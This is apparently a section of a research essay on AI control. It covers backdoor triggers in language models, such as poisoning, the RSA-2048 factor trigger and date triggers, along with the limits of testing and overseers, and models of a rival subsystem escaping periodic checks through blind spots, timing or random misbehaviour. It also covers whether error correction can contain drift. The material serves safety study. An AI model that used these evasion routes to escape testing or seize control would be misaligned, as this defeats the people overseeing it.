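How a hidden behaviour gets into a network also affects how well it can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples cannot give it a trigger condition that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples teaches the network to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the condition by running the same training.

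Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the secret condition was that the number in a certain position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised the condition in new sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but on new sequences both sides scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

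This is fairly reassuring about patterns that ordinary training produces by accident. A planner is more dangerous because it could choose a trigger by reasoning instead of learning one from labels. It could also write the trigger directly into the weights if the system's limits on self-modification had a gap.

The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of secret strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko used an existing tool to search the corrupted model for likely triggers, then labelled them by how the model responded. With one or two strings, the defender learned the condition as easily from these examples as from correctly labelled ones, but with ten, the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

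### Triggers that no tester can produce

Some triggers are easy to recognise but infeasible to produce. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication. When Hubinger wrote the post, nobody had published them, so even a tester who fully understood the model's plan could not have set it off, though somebody would probably publish the factors eventually.

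Hubinger suggests a trigger that doesn't involve cryptography: the date, which would often distinguish training from real use. A tester can write a false date, but might struggle to invent convincing future events to match it. A rival could also wait for something that may not exist, so that nobody could prove the trigger was possible.

Christiano also proposes a remedy, which is to test a part on descriptions of situations instead of actual inputs. An adversary describes a situation, such as one where the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to occur and how likely the part is to behave unacceptably if it does. If the first probability is 10 percent and the second is 90 percent, the situation adds about 9 percentage points to the risk. The overseer cannot test the part in the actual situation, so it has to estimate the second probability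 from the part's internals.

An inspector with full access could also try editing a part's beliefs directly. Forethought suggests doing this to see, for example, what a system would do if it were convinced that nobody was testing it. The inspector might similarly make a part behave as if it had just checked the factors and found them correct. But it would first have to find where the part stores the result of that check, and a planner could scramble that section of its computation.

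A rival that cannot tell tests from real decisions could still gamble by misbehaving at random. Suppose that tests and real decisions look exactly alike, and that a part passes n tests before making m real decisions. If all rates of misbehaviour were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in those decisions is

m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one misbehavior is 0.1 percent over the next 1,000 decisions but 50 percent over the next million. A rival that chose its rate of misbehavior to maximize its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once would do only slightly better. With 1,000 tests and ten real decisions, its overall chance of success would be about 0.4 percent. A unified AI could run 100 tests per decision for a few very important choices, but probably not for billions of routine ones. Hubinger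 also warns that the calculation fails if the part can detect any difference between tests and real decisions.

### A race over ten periods

A rival that must gather power gives the system more than one chance to catch it. Suppose a rival's influence, such as its share of memory or votes, doubles every period, and it can take over after ten doublings. Suppose also that the system has a 50 percent chance of finding and removing it in each period, which is slightly worse than the best tool's success rate per run in the audits of current models.

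If ten checks each have a 50 percent chance of catching a rival and are independent, the rival escapes all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But the checks could instead all catch the same half of possible rivals and always miss the rest. Then half of all rivals escape, however often the system repeats the checks. This is a common-cause failure, and a rival that knows the checks will try to be in the half they miss.

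A long-lived system also has to win the race many times. If 1,000 rivals arise separately and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62 percent.

A second check in each period helps enormously if the two checks fail independently, but even a small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit.

| Checks in each period | Chance that one rival succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
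|---|---|---|
| One, independent of the others | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| Two, all independent | About 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Two, but no check can see 1 rival in 20,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| Two, but no check can see 1 rival in 100 | About 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% |
| Any number, but no check can see half of all rivals | At least 1 in 2 | Nearly 100% |

The other tools vary in how much they help. If limits on self-modification make each doubling take two periods, the rival faces 20 checks instead of ten, which helps as much as adding a second independent check to each period. If voting among copies requires the rival to have 32 times as much influence, it has to double 15 times instead of ten, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 rivals succeeds falls from 62 to 3 percent. Restoring a clean copy every five periods would stop the rival at 32 times its original influence, unless it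 could carry some of its gains past the reset. Preventing half of the rivals from arising would only reduce the chance that at least one succeeds from 62 to 39 percent. Retraining can even increase that chance if it teaches rivals to avoid the detectors.

These calculations assume that the 1,000 rivals differ enough for one to fall in a blind spot while another does not. If the same conditions keep producing the same rival, a blind spot that covers 1 percent of possible rivals leaves a 1 percent chance that the system would miss all 1,000 and a 99 percent chance that it would be able to detect every one. The system would then be much more likely to last than if the rivals differed.

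The rival also has some control over when and how fast it grows. If it found a way to double its influence twice between checks, it would face only five checks, and its chance of passing them all would rise to 1 in 32. It could prepare for this while dormant, when its influence isn't growing and there may be little for the checks to find. More frequent checks would help only if they could detect something during that preparation.

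### Are the testers as capable as the parts they test?

Forethought is more optimistic, mainly because it assumes the testers are at least as capable as the AI they test. If a flaw would let the AI realise it was being tested, an equally capable tester should notice the flaw first and remove it. The tester could then design situations in which the AI was unsure whether its decision was real. If the AI chose an action because it would harm the institution, the tester should also be able to see the harm.

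The assumption is plausible when copies of one model test one another. But Taylor's rocket example suggests that equal ability isn't enough. The agent could be as clever as the subprocess and still lose, because the subprocess already had the result of a long calculation. A part that had spent ten years on one subject could have the same kind of advantage over a tester new to the subject. The tester could also study it for ten years, but this would use as much computation as the original work and might expose the tester to whatever had corrupted the part.

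The testers also have to catch every attempt, and the rival chooses when to make one. Suppose the two sides are equally capable and each produces one new idea a day, and that each of the rival's ideas has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one the testers didn't anticipate. The rival would probably have such an idea within two years.

A system that improves itself will sometimes have to test parts that are more capable than the testers. Forethought says that an institution could avoid this by never improving its AI technology. Hubinger considers a less drastic approach, in which an older, trusted version of a model oversees the current one. When the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, it searches the model's history to find when the behaviour began, and training resumes from just before that point. This works only if the model cannot learn to deceive the older version between checks. Smaller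 steps make such deception less likely, but the overseer also has to advance, and any rival that one overseer misses may be part of the next.

### Can error correction contain drift forever?

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless aliens interfere. It admits that its arguments don't rule out every source of drift. But it thinks an institution could make self-replicating programs very unlikely to arise by accident, because digital error correction would remove nearly all the copying errors that let biological viruses evolve. AI systems would still vary because of their different experiences, but frequent resets would limit that variation, and supervisors could look for any fault that seemed to be spreading.

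The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written many summaries of Landry's arguments, believe no AI that keeps learning and acting in the world can contain its own drift indefinitely. They start from the amount of monitoring this would take. A piece of code interacts with other code, the hardware underneath and the outside world. Tracking all its effects would take many other pieces of code, each with its own effects. Making the system larger would not help, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts.

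They also argue that errors become harder to define at higher levels of a system. A computer can find a flipped bit by comparing it with another copy. It can find damage to a message by recalculating a checksum, a short number the sender computed from the original. Antivirus software looks for the signatures of known malicious programs, but it can miss new ones. There may be no reference copy for how a goal should apply to a situation nobody has met before. As the system adds new kinds of parts, it needs new kinds of inspectors, which also have to change and can go wrong themselves.

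Correction takes time, and a new part's effects may spread while inspectors are still examining it. In chaotic systems, even a tiny effect can grow very large. The parts that keep spreading will tend to be those whose effects the inspectors miss.

Critics of this view answer that an AI with the right goals would understand the danger and act to prevent it. It could design robust successors, choose which parts to keep instead of leaving this to selection, and shut itself down if nothing else worked. Ellen replies that this assumes the ability in dispute, because good intentions do not let an AI track effects that it cannot measure.

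The two sides disagree most about whether the system has to track all its side effects. A thermostat can keep a room warm without following every molecule of air, by measuring and correcting the temperature. A unified AI might likewise be safe if every takeover required one of a few steps it could measure, such as writing to the protected core or gaining votes. Landry and Ellen give good reasons to think that some effects will always go unmonitored, but neither they nor Forethought show whether those effects are enough to take over the system. The thermostat comparison is weaker against a planner, which, unlike air molecules, can look for ways to avoid affecting what the system measures.

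"Indefinitely" is also a demanding standard, because even a tiny risk of losing control, if it never falls, eventually adds up to near certainty. To have a good chance of lasting forever, the system has to keep reducing that risk. If the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Forethought expects an institution to become more stable as it gains knowledge and invests more in protection. Landry and Ellen expect each new layer of the system to bring errors that the old methods cannot correct, so the risk would not keep falling.
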